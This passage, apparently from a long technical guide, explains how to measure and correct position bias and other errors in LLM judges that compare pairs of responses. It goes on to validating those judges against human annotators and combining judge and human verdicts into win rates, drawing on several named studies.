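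q = (forward − reversed) / 2

b = (forward + reversed) / 2

Suppose a judge favours the first response by a margin of 2 in the forward order, where the candidate comes first, and by 0 in the reversed order. The judge then has a slight preference for the candidate (q = 1) and an equally strong bias towards the first position (b = 1). If the margin is 1 in both orders, the judge has chosen the first response both times, which shows position bias (b = 1) but no preference between the two responses (q = 0).

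Gondara and colleagues applied the formulas to 500 candidates for each judge and averaged the results.

| Judge | Preference for the candidate (q) | Bias towards first position (b) | Ties when a response faced itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 42.3% |

The researchers expected q to be negative because they had chosen fixed responses that were better than average. The values of b show that DeepSeek and Qwen favoured the second position, while Nemotron strongly favoured the first. Nemotron had almost no preference between the candidates and the fixed responses, but its average margin in the forward order was about 0.82 (−0.07 + 0.89). Using only that order would have suggested that it rated the candidates higher.

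The last column comes from a check that does not rely on the equations. Each fixed response was also one of the candidates, so the judges sometimes compared a text with itself. In those comparisons, only position could produce a winner. Nemotron's average margin was 0.92, close to its estimated bias of 0.89. DeepSeek and Qwen nearly always declared a tie, although both showed a bias when the two responses differed. The judges in the 2023 test also passed this check. Comparing an output with itself can therefore expose a severe bias, but a judge that passes may still have a milder one.

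Gondara and colleagues checked whether each judge's preferences followed the difference between the two responses' GPT-4 scores, because a judge could prefer the worse responses and still have a plausible average q. The correlation was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and only 0.10 for Nemotron.

The method assumes that preference and bias add together, and that the step from a tie to "slightly better" is as large as the step from "slightly better" to "much better". It can also give wrong estimates near the ends of the scale. If q is 2 and b is 1, the forward margin should be 3, but the judge cannot report more than 2. The reversed margin is −1, so the formulas give a q of 1.5 and a b of 0.5, both too low. An average b can also hide opposite biases on different kinds of pairs.

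### Biases that vary with the judge and the prompt

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use a version of the same idea that avoids the limits of the scale. It works with the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks A over B, which has no maximum. If θ (theta) is the preference for A and β (beta) is the bias towards the first position, then

log-odds with A first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds with B first = 2θ − 2β

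With only one order, the evaluator has one equation and two unknowns, and so cannot tell a strong preference for A from a strong bias towards the first position. With both orders, the position bias β is the difference between the two log-odds, divided by four. Zhang and colleagues had the judges' verdicts but not their probabilities, so they estimated β from many pairs.

On pairs of news summaries, the estimated position bias was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values mean a bias towards the second summary. If two summaries are equally good and the judge names a winner, these estimates imply odds of about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1 in favour of the second. In the raw verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on only one.

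A judge's position bias can also reverse when the prompt layout changes. In the Guardian experiment, one layout put the article before the summaries and the other put it after them. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders on 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, though in one of the seven the difference was tiny.

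An evaluator has to measure position bias for the particular judge, task and prompt template, and measure it again if any of them changes. The three judges in 2023 favoured the first output, but an evaluator can't correct for the bias by assuming that judges always do.

### Fixed order, random order and both orders

Keeping one system in the same position throughout is the worst arrangement for LLM judges, as it is for human annotators. Gondara and colleagues' tournament had a similar flaw because it always showed the earlier-listed response first. The listing order was almost unrelated to quality, so with four responses per prompt, the first-listed and the last-listed should each have won about 25% of the time. Nemotron chose the first-listed response on 67.5% of prompts, and DeepSeek chose the last-listed on 44.6%.

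To counter position bias, Zheng and colleagues suggest either putting the outputs in random order or judging each pair in both orders and declaring a winner only if the two verdicts agree.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality on 30% of pairs and picks the better answer on the rest. System B's answer is better than system A's on 60% of pairs in both groups.

| Procedure | Calls per pair | B wins | A wins | Ties |
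|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1 | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| Random order | 1 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Both orders, consistent verdicts only | 2 | 42% | 28% | 30% |

Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 30% of pairs and considers quality on the other 70%, where system B beats system A 60% of the time. If A always comes first, B wins only 42% of all pairs, so the worse system appears to be better. If the order is random, B also wins half of the pairs decided by position, for a total of 57%. The better system then wins, but its lead looks smaller than it is because 30% of the verdicts are effectively random.

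Judging each pair in both orders identifies the pairs that the judge decides by position, and these count as ties. B then wins 42 of every 70 remaining pairs, the correct 60%. If each tie counts as half a win, B's win rate is 57%, the same as with random order.

The decided pairs give the right answer here only because the judge's bias was unrelated to which system was better. Real judges may rely on position mostly when the outputs are close. Suppose that A is clearly better on 40 of 100 pairs, B is clearly better on 30, and B is slightly better on the other 30, which the judge decides by position. B is better on 60% of pairs, but it wins only 30 of the 70 decided pairs, or 43%. Randomizing the order gives B 45% on average, because it wins about half of the close pairs. Neither method can correct the result, because the judge doesn't detect which output is better in the close pairs.

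When the judge gives margins, an evaluator can also combine the two orders without discarding verdicts that flip. If the judge rates A much better when A comes first, and B slightly better when B comes first, the formula gives A a preference of 0.5, where the stricter rule would record a tie. Zarei and colleagues added up margins this way when comparing their judges' verdicts with one another.

### The cost of judging both orders

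Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how easily the evaluator can get more pairs. In the example with B better on 60% of pairs, and with ties counted as half a win, judging 200 pairs in both orders gives a win rate with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Judging the same pairs once in random order gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Judging 400 different pairs once in random order takes as many calls as judging 200 pairs twice, and gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Random order is therefore better if the evaluator only wants a win rate and has plenty of inputs. Using both orders is better when pairs are scarce or when each verdict matters, such as when someone will use the winning output.

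Keeping only consistent verdicts also leaves some pairs without a winner. Huang and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with people's preferences, first using one order and then requiring the same verdict in both orders. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the judge named a winner, and accuracy is the share of those winners that people also preferred.

| Judge | Coverage, one order | Accuracy, one order | Coverage, both orders | Accuracy, both orders |
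|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 98.1% | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

The rule raised accuracy for the first four judges only by withdrawing verdicts, many of which were right. It never changed a winner, so the rise does not mean that the judges made better decisions. For GPT-5.5, it withdrew about 12 verdicts for every 100 pairs. Roughly six of these agreed with people and five or six did not, so as a group they were little better than guesses. A more lenient rule keeps the winner if the judge names one in one order and declares a tie in the other. This gave GPT-5.5 a coverage of 87.0% with almost the same accuracy, 88.4%.

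A judge can choose the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. On the pairs where Qwen3.5-plus chose the same edit in both orders, people preferred the other edit nearly two-thirds of the time. Swapping the answers can reveal position bias, but a judge with another bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can still make the same choice in both orders.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, found that verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped were more accurate than those that changed, but still often wrong. They tested four small open models on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with a reference verdict for each pair. The judges changed their verdicts on 31–50% of the pairs. The verdict from the first order matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs with consistent verdicts and 47–51% of the others.

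In the second range, a figure near 50% for the first order means only that neither order was much more accurate than the other. When a judge flips, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the reference, so its accuracy over both orders is always 50%. Even stable verdicts were wrong on 31–40% of pairs, which is the more useful result.

### Prompts that reduce flips

An evaluator can also try to make the judge less sensitive to order. Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgements to GPT-4's prompt, and its consistency on the near-identical answers rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. The longer prompt made each call four times as expensive. They did not use this prompt in their main experiments, and they warned that the examples might introduce new biases and that a more consistent judge might not be more accurate.

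In the Guardian experiment, adding a tie option to the basic prompt, so that the judge need not choose when it sees no difference, made the two orders disagree more often in six of eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5 mini's verdicts disagreed on 27.1% of pairs without the option. Adding it cut outright reversals to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs the judge declared a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet the share of pairs on which its verdicts disagreed rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The new wording evidently strengthened its preference for the first summary.

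Zarei and colleagues had more success when they combined the tie option with written analysis. As in PrePair, the judge first analysed each summary without seeing the other. It then saw both analyses and compared the summaries on informativeness, factual consistency, coherence and fluency. Its verdicts in the two orders disagreed 44–65% less often than when it compared the summaries on the same criteria with neither the analyses nor the tie option.

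Much of this drop in disagreement came from judges declaring more ties. With the summaries before the article, GPT-4o mini's disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4%, but the share of comparisons in which the same summary won both times also fell, from 17.8% to 8.9%. In more than half of comparisons, the judge now declared a tie in both orders. Across all judges and layouts, the combined method produced a stable winner in only 9–29% of comparisons. Those ties may be right, because the summaries were very similar, but Zarei and colleagues collected no human verdicts to confirm this. Anyone reporting a flip rate should also report how often the judge named a stable winner, because a judge that tied every pair would have no flips.

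Most of the remaining disagreement concerned informativeness. The median disagreement rate was 42.7% for informativeness and 4.0% for fluency. To judge informativeness, the model has to decide which facts matter most, and two summaries of equal length can leave out different ones. The judges mostly called the summaries equally fluent.

### Predicting a flip from one call

It is hard to tell from the texts which pairs are likely to flip, so an evaluator can't easily swap only those pairs, which could save many calls. Zarei and colleagues measured how similar the two summaries in each pair were, on a scale where 1 means the same, and found an average of 0.876 for pairs that flipped and 0.868 for pairs that did not.

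Shaik and colleagues looked inside the judge instead. As a language model processes text, it represents what it has read so far as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded one such list, h, just before the judge wrote its verdict, and trained a simple formula to predict a flip from it:

probability of a flip = σ(w · h + c)

The formula multiplies each number in h by a learned weight from w, adds up the results and a constant c, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. The researchers needed verdicts in both orders to train the formula, but only the first call to use it afterward.

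They scored the formula by how often it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen flipping pair than to a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing would score 0.5. On JudgeBench pairs not used in training, the formula scored from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. For every judge, it outperformed a prediction based on the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of its possible verdicts, the lengths of the responses and the response it had chosen. Without further training, it scored from 0.69 to 0.85 on pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions.

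When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, no verdicts changed, but swapping the responses changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge. This suggests that the formula was detecting more than random answers.

With such a formula, an evaluator could judge every pair once and rejudge only the risky ones in the swapped order. Shaik and colleagues did not test how many calls this would save or how many flips it would miss. The formula also requires access to the judge's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide for their closed models. With those models, an evaluator can still judge a random sample of pairs in both orders to estimate how common flips are, then decide whether to pay for two calls on every pair.

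## Checking a pairwise judge against people

A judge that picks the same answer in both orders may still prefer answers that people dislike. To check for this, an evaluator has people judge some of the same pairs and measures how often the judge's verdicts match theirs. This agreement rate is easy to misread because it depends on how hard the pairs were and how often people agree with one another.

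### Designing the check

The pairs used to check a judge should come from its intended use. A company that wants a judge to compare versions of its customer-service chatbot should sample two versions' answers to real customer questions. A judge that does well on a public collection of pairs may do worse on these, because the two answers will often be much more alike.

Several people should judge each pair without knowing which system wrote which answer or what the automated judge chose. Seeing the judge's choice can change their votes. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgement when their vote differed from it and asked whether it was reasonable. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some had probably overlooked something, so their second verdict may have been better. But counting the changed votes would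 overstate how well GPT-4 predicts what people choose on their own.

The evaluator should also divide the pairs into a development set, for writing the judge's prompt, and a test set, for measuring the finished judge. Suppose 20 different prompts would each match people on 75% of pairs in the long run. On a set of 100 pairs, the best-scoring of the 20 would typically match on about 83% if the prompts' errors were independent. Prompts for the same judge share many errors, so the real effect is smaller, but the chosen prompt's score still tends to be too high. Measuring that prompt on a fresh test set removes this bias.

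With 200 test pairs and a true agreement of 75%, the measured figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If only 20 of those pairs are in Spanish, the margin for Spanish is about 19 points. An evaluator who needs results for each language or subject should therefore set a minimum number of pairs for each one.

### The human benchmark

A judge that agrees with people on 75% of pairs is poor if people agree with one another on 95%, but about as good as can be expected if they agree on 70%. The evaluator therefore has to measure how often people agree with one another on the same pairs, and calculate the judge's agreement in the same way, as if it were one more annotator.

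A judge's agreement with people is hard to compare with people's agreement with each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human–human agreement is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is 67%, twice as high, even though it cast the same vote as two of them.

Comparing the judge with the majority vote can be just as misleading. Suppose three annotators and a judge are each right on 80% of pairs, and their errors are independent. Any two annotators agree on 68% of pairs. The majority of the three is right on about 90%, so the judge agrees with the majority on 74%. The judge looks better than the annotators if its 74% agreement with the majority is compared with their 68% agreement with each other, even though it is only as accurate as each of them.

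To compare a judge with human annotators, an evaluator can leave out each annotator in turn and measure how often that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators. Both rates then come from comparing one voter with the same group.

### GPT-4 and MT-Bench

For the best-known result of this kind, Zheng and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six chatbots. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The table shows the figures for the opening questions.

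| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The claim of "over 80%" comes from the row without ties, which leaves out about 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie if GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers were swapped, so the higher figure excludes many of the pairs on which GPT-4 was inconsistent. The lower figure, which includes ties, is more relevant to a developer who needs a winner for every pair.

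Zheng and colleagues also calculated an upper limit for any judge by measuring how often individual people agreed with the majority vote, which was 90% of the time without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% without ties was fairly close to the limit, but its 66% with ties was well below it. The limit is somewhat too high because each person's own vote counted toward the majority.

### Easy pairs, subjects and languages

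GPT-4's agreement with people also rose with the gap between the two chatbots' win rates, from about 70% when the rates were similar to nearly 100% when they were far apart. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as a chatbot, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. Agreement is likely to be closer to 70% when a developer compares two versions of one chatbot.

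Average agreement can hide a judge's poor performance on close pairs. If a judge matches people on 98% of easy pairs and 55% of close ones, its overall agreement is 89% when 80% of the test pairs are easy and 77% when half are. In both cases, the judge is almost useless for close pairs. Easy pairs also raise kappa, which corrects for chance agreement but not for difficulty.

The evaluator should report agreement separately for easy and close pairs. The evaluator can sort pairs by the human votes, for example by separating unanimous pairs from those that split two to one, or by the gap between the two systems' overall win rates.

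A judge's reliability can vary as much between subjects as between levels of difficulty. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two chatbots' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. It did this even on problems it could solve when asked directly. When it was given a reference answer, it made the mistake in 3 of 20. A judge like this could score well on average on a test set of mostly writing tasks and still be unusable for maths.

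*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers to exam questions in 15 languages. One answer in each pair was correct, so the researchers could measure accuracy without human verdicts. The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them did little better than chance. The gaps were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

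When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges leaned towards the English one, especially if the question was also in English. A company that checks its judge only on pairs in a single language could miss this bias, which matters if its chatbot sometimes replies in the wrong language. The questions came from exams, which test knowledge, so the gaps may differ for tone or style.

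### Dementia care

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to talk with people who have dementia, using another model to play the patient. Six caregivers and four other experts compared the trained model's responses with those of other models. Three of the ten judged each of 400 pairs, choosing one response or a tie.

Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. The LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, had a kappa of 0.64 with the majority vote and matched it on 81.3% of pairs.

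The judge did about as well as another typical annotator would have, which is a good result. Its kappa was higher, but it was measured against the majority of three annotators, which is more reliable than any one of them. In a simple model with two equally common verdicts and independent errors, annotators who have a kappa of 0.52 with each other would each be right on about 86% of pairs. Another annotator of the same quality would have a kappa of 0.64 with the majority.

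Annotators agreed with each other much less on harder comparisons. Kappa was 0.78 when the rival was Qwen3.5-9B, a much weaker model, and 0.43 when it was GPT-5.4. On the close pairs, some annotators cared more about natural conversation, and others about calming the patient and making safe progress with the care task. The study does not report the judge's agreement with people for each rival, so agreement on the close pairs may be much lower than the overall 81.3%.

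The judge and the majority differed on 75 pairs. On 51 of these, people declared a tie and the judge named a winner. On the other 24, or 6% of all pairs, the judge picked the opposite winner from people, often because it gave more credit than they did for following a recognised care strategy.

The judge scored each conversation separately. The researchers then subtracted one score from the other and declared a tie if the gap was no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose 0.05 because it was the median gap among pairs that people had tied, so about half of the human ties were bound to count as wins or losses. They also set this threshold using the pairs they tested the judge on, although varying it from 0.03 to 0.08 changed kappa by less than 0.03. The study is evidence about comparing separate scores, and a judge that saw both responses together might do better or worse.

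### An hour for each comparison

Automated judges are most tempting where human verdicts are expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal or engineering documents. The tasks took professionals an average of seven hours. Experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

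Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For their main results on 220 tasks, OpenAI researchers ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. To save time, they trained a model to imitate the experts' verdicts. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader's agreement rate as only 5 percentage points below that of human experts, but the gap looks larger after correcting for chance. If the verdicts split evenly between two outcomes, kappa is 0.32 for the grader and 0.42 for the experts, so the grader achieved about three-quarters as much agreement beyond chance as the experts did. The researchers still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

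The blinding was also imperfect, because the researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. If experts recognised a model and favoured it, an automated grader trained on their verdicts could learn the same preference.

Others have since used these tasks with ordinary LLM judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much useful work AI systems do per unit of energy, compared three small commercial models as judges and found that any two of them agreed on 72% to 77% of pairs. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched human experts on 23 of 32 pairs (72%). This is close to the agreement between experts in GDPval, but with so few pairs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%. All 32 pairs involved one AI system, GLM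 5.2, and the study counted ties as wins.

### Judging research proposals

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. The researchers estimate that people would have done so in 77%.

Most of the work went into finding pairs with a trustworthy label. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each group of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with one other person. Before the discussions, the preferences implied by their scores agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among judgements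 in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which the same confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. To estimate human performance, they compared each label with the scores of people who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Excluding ties, these scores matched the label 77% of the time.

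The 77% therefore applies to pairs the researchers had selected for being clear, and does not measure how often safety researchers agree on proposals in general. It may also be a little low for these pairs, since the scores being compared often come from different people, who use the scale differently.

Fable 5's 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it was only just better than guessing. The real uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a proposal. The other models' results were consistent with chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Showing it both proposals at once made little difference, since it reached 58% when it rated them one at a time.

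The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models could not search the web. With more time, people might have agreed with each other more, and the gap between them and the best model might have narrowed or widened.

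### Correcting the judge's win rate

A human sample can also correct a judge's results. Suppose that a company compares its old chatbot, A, with a new one, B. In a sample that people have also judged, the judge picks B on 85% of the pairs where people prefer B, and on 25% of the pairs where they prefer A. If people prefer B on a share p of all pairs, the judge should pick B on

observed = 0.85p + 0.25(1 − p)

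Solving for p gives

p = (observed − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25)

If the judge picks B on 58% of pairs, B's corrected win rate is 0.33 / 0.60, or 55%.

The formula assumes that there are no ties and that the two rates from the sample hold for every pair the judge assesses. The rates may change if the systems do. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's win rate was about 10 percentage points higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25 points higher when Claude-v1 was the judge. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to say whether the models favoured their own answers. But if a judge does favour one system, rates measured on two other systems will not correct for it. A judge that favours long answers causes a similar problem when a new prompt makes only B's answers longer.

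The correction also magnifies errors in the observed share. Dividing by 0.60 makes them 1.7 times as large. With a weaker judge that picked B on 60% of the pairs where people prefer B and 45% of the others, the formula would divide by 0.15 and make errors almost seven times as large. If the first judge picked B on only 20% of pairs, the corrected win rate would be an impossible −8%, which would suggest that the result was due to chance or that the judge's measured rates no longer apply.

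### Combining a few human verdicts with many automated ones

If people have judged a random sample of the pairs in question, there are better ways to use their verdicts. One is a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the judge's win rate and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the pairs that both have assessed:

win rate = judge's win rate on all pairs + average (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

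Each verdict is 1 if B wins and 0 if A wins. If the judge picks B on 58% of all pairs, and on the sample people pick B 3 percentage points less often than the judge does, then people would pick B on an estimated 55% of all pairs. The sample has to be random, but the judge doesn't have to be accurate or have stable error rates, because the sample measures its average error.

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes another method, which replaces each of the judge's verdicts with the probability that a trusted evaluator would prefer B. In the customer-service example, people prefer B on about 81% of the pairs where the judge picks B and 20% of the pairs where it picks A. The estimate is the average of these probabilities, 0.58 × 0.81 + 0.42 × 0.20, which again comes to 55%.

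Sood's method can also use the size of a judge's preference. If z is the judge's score for B minus its score for A, one option is

probability that B is better = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz))

where the evaluator chooses β (beta) to fit the trusted verdicts. On a public dataset with scores from 0 to 1, Sood found a β of 4.26. A lead of 0.1 then means a probability of 60%, and a lead of 0.5 means 89%. The trusted verdicts in this dataset came from GPT-5 and the cheap ones from GPT-4.1 nano, so the result shows how well one model predicts another, not how well it predicts people.

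The table compares the methods when people have judged a random 200 pairs and the judge has assessed those and 2,000 others.

| Method | Standard error of B's win rate |
|---|---|
| 200 human verdicts alone | 3.5 points |
| Correction with the rates of 85% and 25% | 5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 points |
| Averaging the probabilities | 2.9 points |

The correction with the two rates is less precise than ignoring the judge. Averaging the probabilities is the most precise method here, and prediction-powered inference can match it by giving the judge's verdicts less weight. But although the judge matches people on about 80% of pairs, its 2,000 verdicts add only as much precision as about 100 extra human verdicts, and even an unlimited number would add only as much as about 115.

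The correction with the two rates is still useful when the human sample comes from an earlier comparison. Suppose the next chatbot wins 70% of the time and the judge's two rates stay the same. The judge will pick it on 67% of pairs, and the correction will give the true 70%. The old probabilities of 81% and 20% would give only 60%, because they depend on how often people preferred B in the earlier sample.

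Sood recommends fitting the probabilities on one set of data and estimating the win rate on another. The standard error should also account for the uncertainty in the fitted probabilities, for instance by refitting them several times, leaving out a different part of the human sample each time.

Evaluators with several judges and many systems can follow *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which first estimates and removes each judge's position bias. It then estimates the preferences the judges share and the main ways they differ, and uses a small number of human verdicts to find the mixture of these patterns that best matches human judgments.

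This saves human effort because there is less to estimate. To place 20 systems on a scale from human verdicts alone, an evaluator has to estimate 19 numbers. If people's preferences follow the pattern that the judges share, human verdicts only have to determine one number, which is how strongly people hold those preferences. With n human verdicts, N systems and d numbers to estimate, the expected errors are approximately

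human verdicts alone: (N − 1) / 2n

judges' patterns: d / 2n + Δ

where Δ (delta) is the error that remains because people's preferences don't quite fit the judges' patterns. With 20 systems, one pattern and 100 human verdicts, the judges help if Δ is below 0.09. With 10,000 human verdicts they help only if it is below 0.0009. An evaluator should therefore rely less on judges as human verdicts accumulate. DIAL adjusts the balance by checking which setting best predicts human verdicts that it has left out of the calculation.

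### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Another way to combine people and judges is to let the judges decide the clear cases and send the rest to people. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a risk score for this purpose, called SCUR. It applies to a panel of LLM judges that decides by majority vote, and it needs no human labels. The score rises under three conditions:

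- The panel as a whole does not clearly favour either answer.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence does not fit what the other judges' verdicts would predict.
- The verdicts change when the answers swap places or the rubric changes.

SCUR converts each signal into a percentile, z, by comparing the pair with other pairs, and combines the three:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z1)(1 − z2)(1 − z3)]^(1/3)

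With percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the risk is 0.66, compared with a plain average of 0.53. One strong warning therefore counts for more than it would in an average.

On votes from Chatbot Arena, a panel of 17 judges disagreed with the human verdict on 34% of pairs. It disagreed on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores, and therefore on about 49% of the riskier half, where a coin toss would have done almost as well. Having people judge only the riskier half would cost half as much as having them judge every pair, and would lose almost no useful information from the panel. Nearly one in five of the panel's remaining verdicts would still differ from the human one, though some of those differences are probably matters of taste, since each Chatbot Arena vote comes from a single visitor.

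Ba and colleagues warn that a panel of model judges can agree and still be wrong, because models from different companies learn from similar data and can share biases. SCUR detected more of these cases than simpler measures of uncertainty did, but it will still miss an error that all the judges make confidently under every condition.

A team that sends people the pairs a judge is unsure about should also send a random sample of the pairs it is confident about. Suppose a judge is confident on 400 pairs and unsure on 100, and people assess all 100 unsure pairs and a random 50 of the confident ones. Each of those 50 represents eight confident pairs, so it should count eight times in any overall figure. Without this weighting, the unsure pairs would make up two-thirds of the human sample and the judge would seem worse than it is.

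### When people disagree

All these methods use human verdicts as the standard, so they are less informative when annotators disagree with one another. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared each of 60 AI-generated research proposals with one derived from a published paper. The AI's proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. All three students agreed on only 5–12% of pairs, depending on the criterion, and they would have agreed on about 11% if they had each picked a win, loss or tie at random. Their majority verdicts were therefore close to random, and matching most of them would be little evidence that a judge is accurate.

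The right response to a disagreement depends on why people disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or information could resolve these. In 23%, the two people had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment might settle. In another 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, so no amount of care would produce a single right verdict.

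When tastes differ, the majority vote can exaggerate a system's lead. Suppose that on every question, 60% of customers prefer chatbot B's answer. If a company asks enough people about each pair and records only the majority's choice, B wins 100% of the time. If it counts every vote, B gets 60% of the votes, which better describes what customers will think. A judge that always picks B matches the majority perfectly but matches a randomly chosen customer only 60% of the time, which is the highest rate any judge could reach.

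When people disagree about which answer is better, the evaluator can ask the judge to predict the share of people who would prefer each one. If 60% of people prefer answer B, a judge that predicts 60% is right, and one that predicts 100% is off by 40 points. Measuring these shares takes more than three people per pair, because three votes can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

The company can also decide whose preferences count. In the dementia study, caregivers who valued natural conversation and those who valued calming the patient could each have been consistent within their own group. A judge with a separate question for each quality could match both groups, but the care provider would have to choose how much weight to give each quality.

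## From single verdicts to a win rate or a ranking

Once people or an LLM judge have compared the pairs, the evaluator combines the verdicts into a win rate or a ranking. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 prompts, and A wins 45 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20. A's win rate depends on how the evaluator counts the ties.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as nothing | 45 / 100 | 45% |
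| Count as half a win | (45 + 10) / 100 | 55% |
| Leave out | 45 / 80 | 56% |

The first rule makes A look like the weaker system, although A won more often than B. B's win rate under that rule is 35%, so the two rates add to only 80%. LangChain's sample code for LangSmith follows the same rule, recording a tie as 0 for both outputs. A developer who averages those scores should compare A's 0.45 with B's 0.35 rather than with 0.50, or change the code to give each output 0.5 for a tie.

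The other two rules always agree on which of two systems is ahead, but not on the size of the lead. If A wins 4 comparisons, loses 1 and ties 95, its win rate is 51.5% when ties count as half wins and 80% when ties are dropped. The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of systems compared against the same baseline. A system with 60 wins and 40 losses scores 60% under both rules, while one with 10 wins, 5 losses and 85 ties scores 52.5% with half wins and 67% without the ties. Evaluators should therefore publish the wins, losses and ties as well as the win rate.

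### What a tie means

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two systems are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of comparisons were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates after draws improved prediction accuracy by an average of 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the draws still had to be predicted. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference.

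Draws depended more on the question than on the gap between the two models' ratings. They were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective, but only 4–11% less likely among the tenth of votes with the widest gaps between the models' ratings.

An evaluator who only wants to rank models can therefore leave out ties without losing much. A company deciding whether to replace its chatbot should keep them, because if 85% of comparisons tie, most customers will notice little change.

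### How much of a win rate is luck

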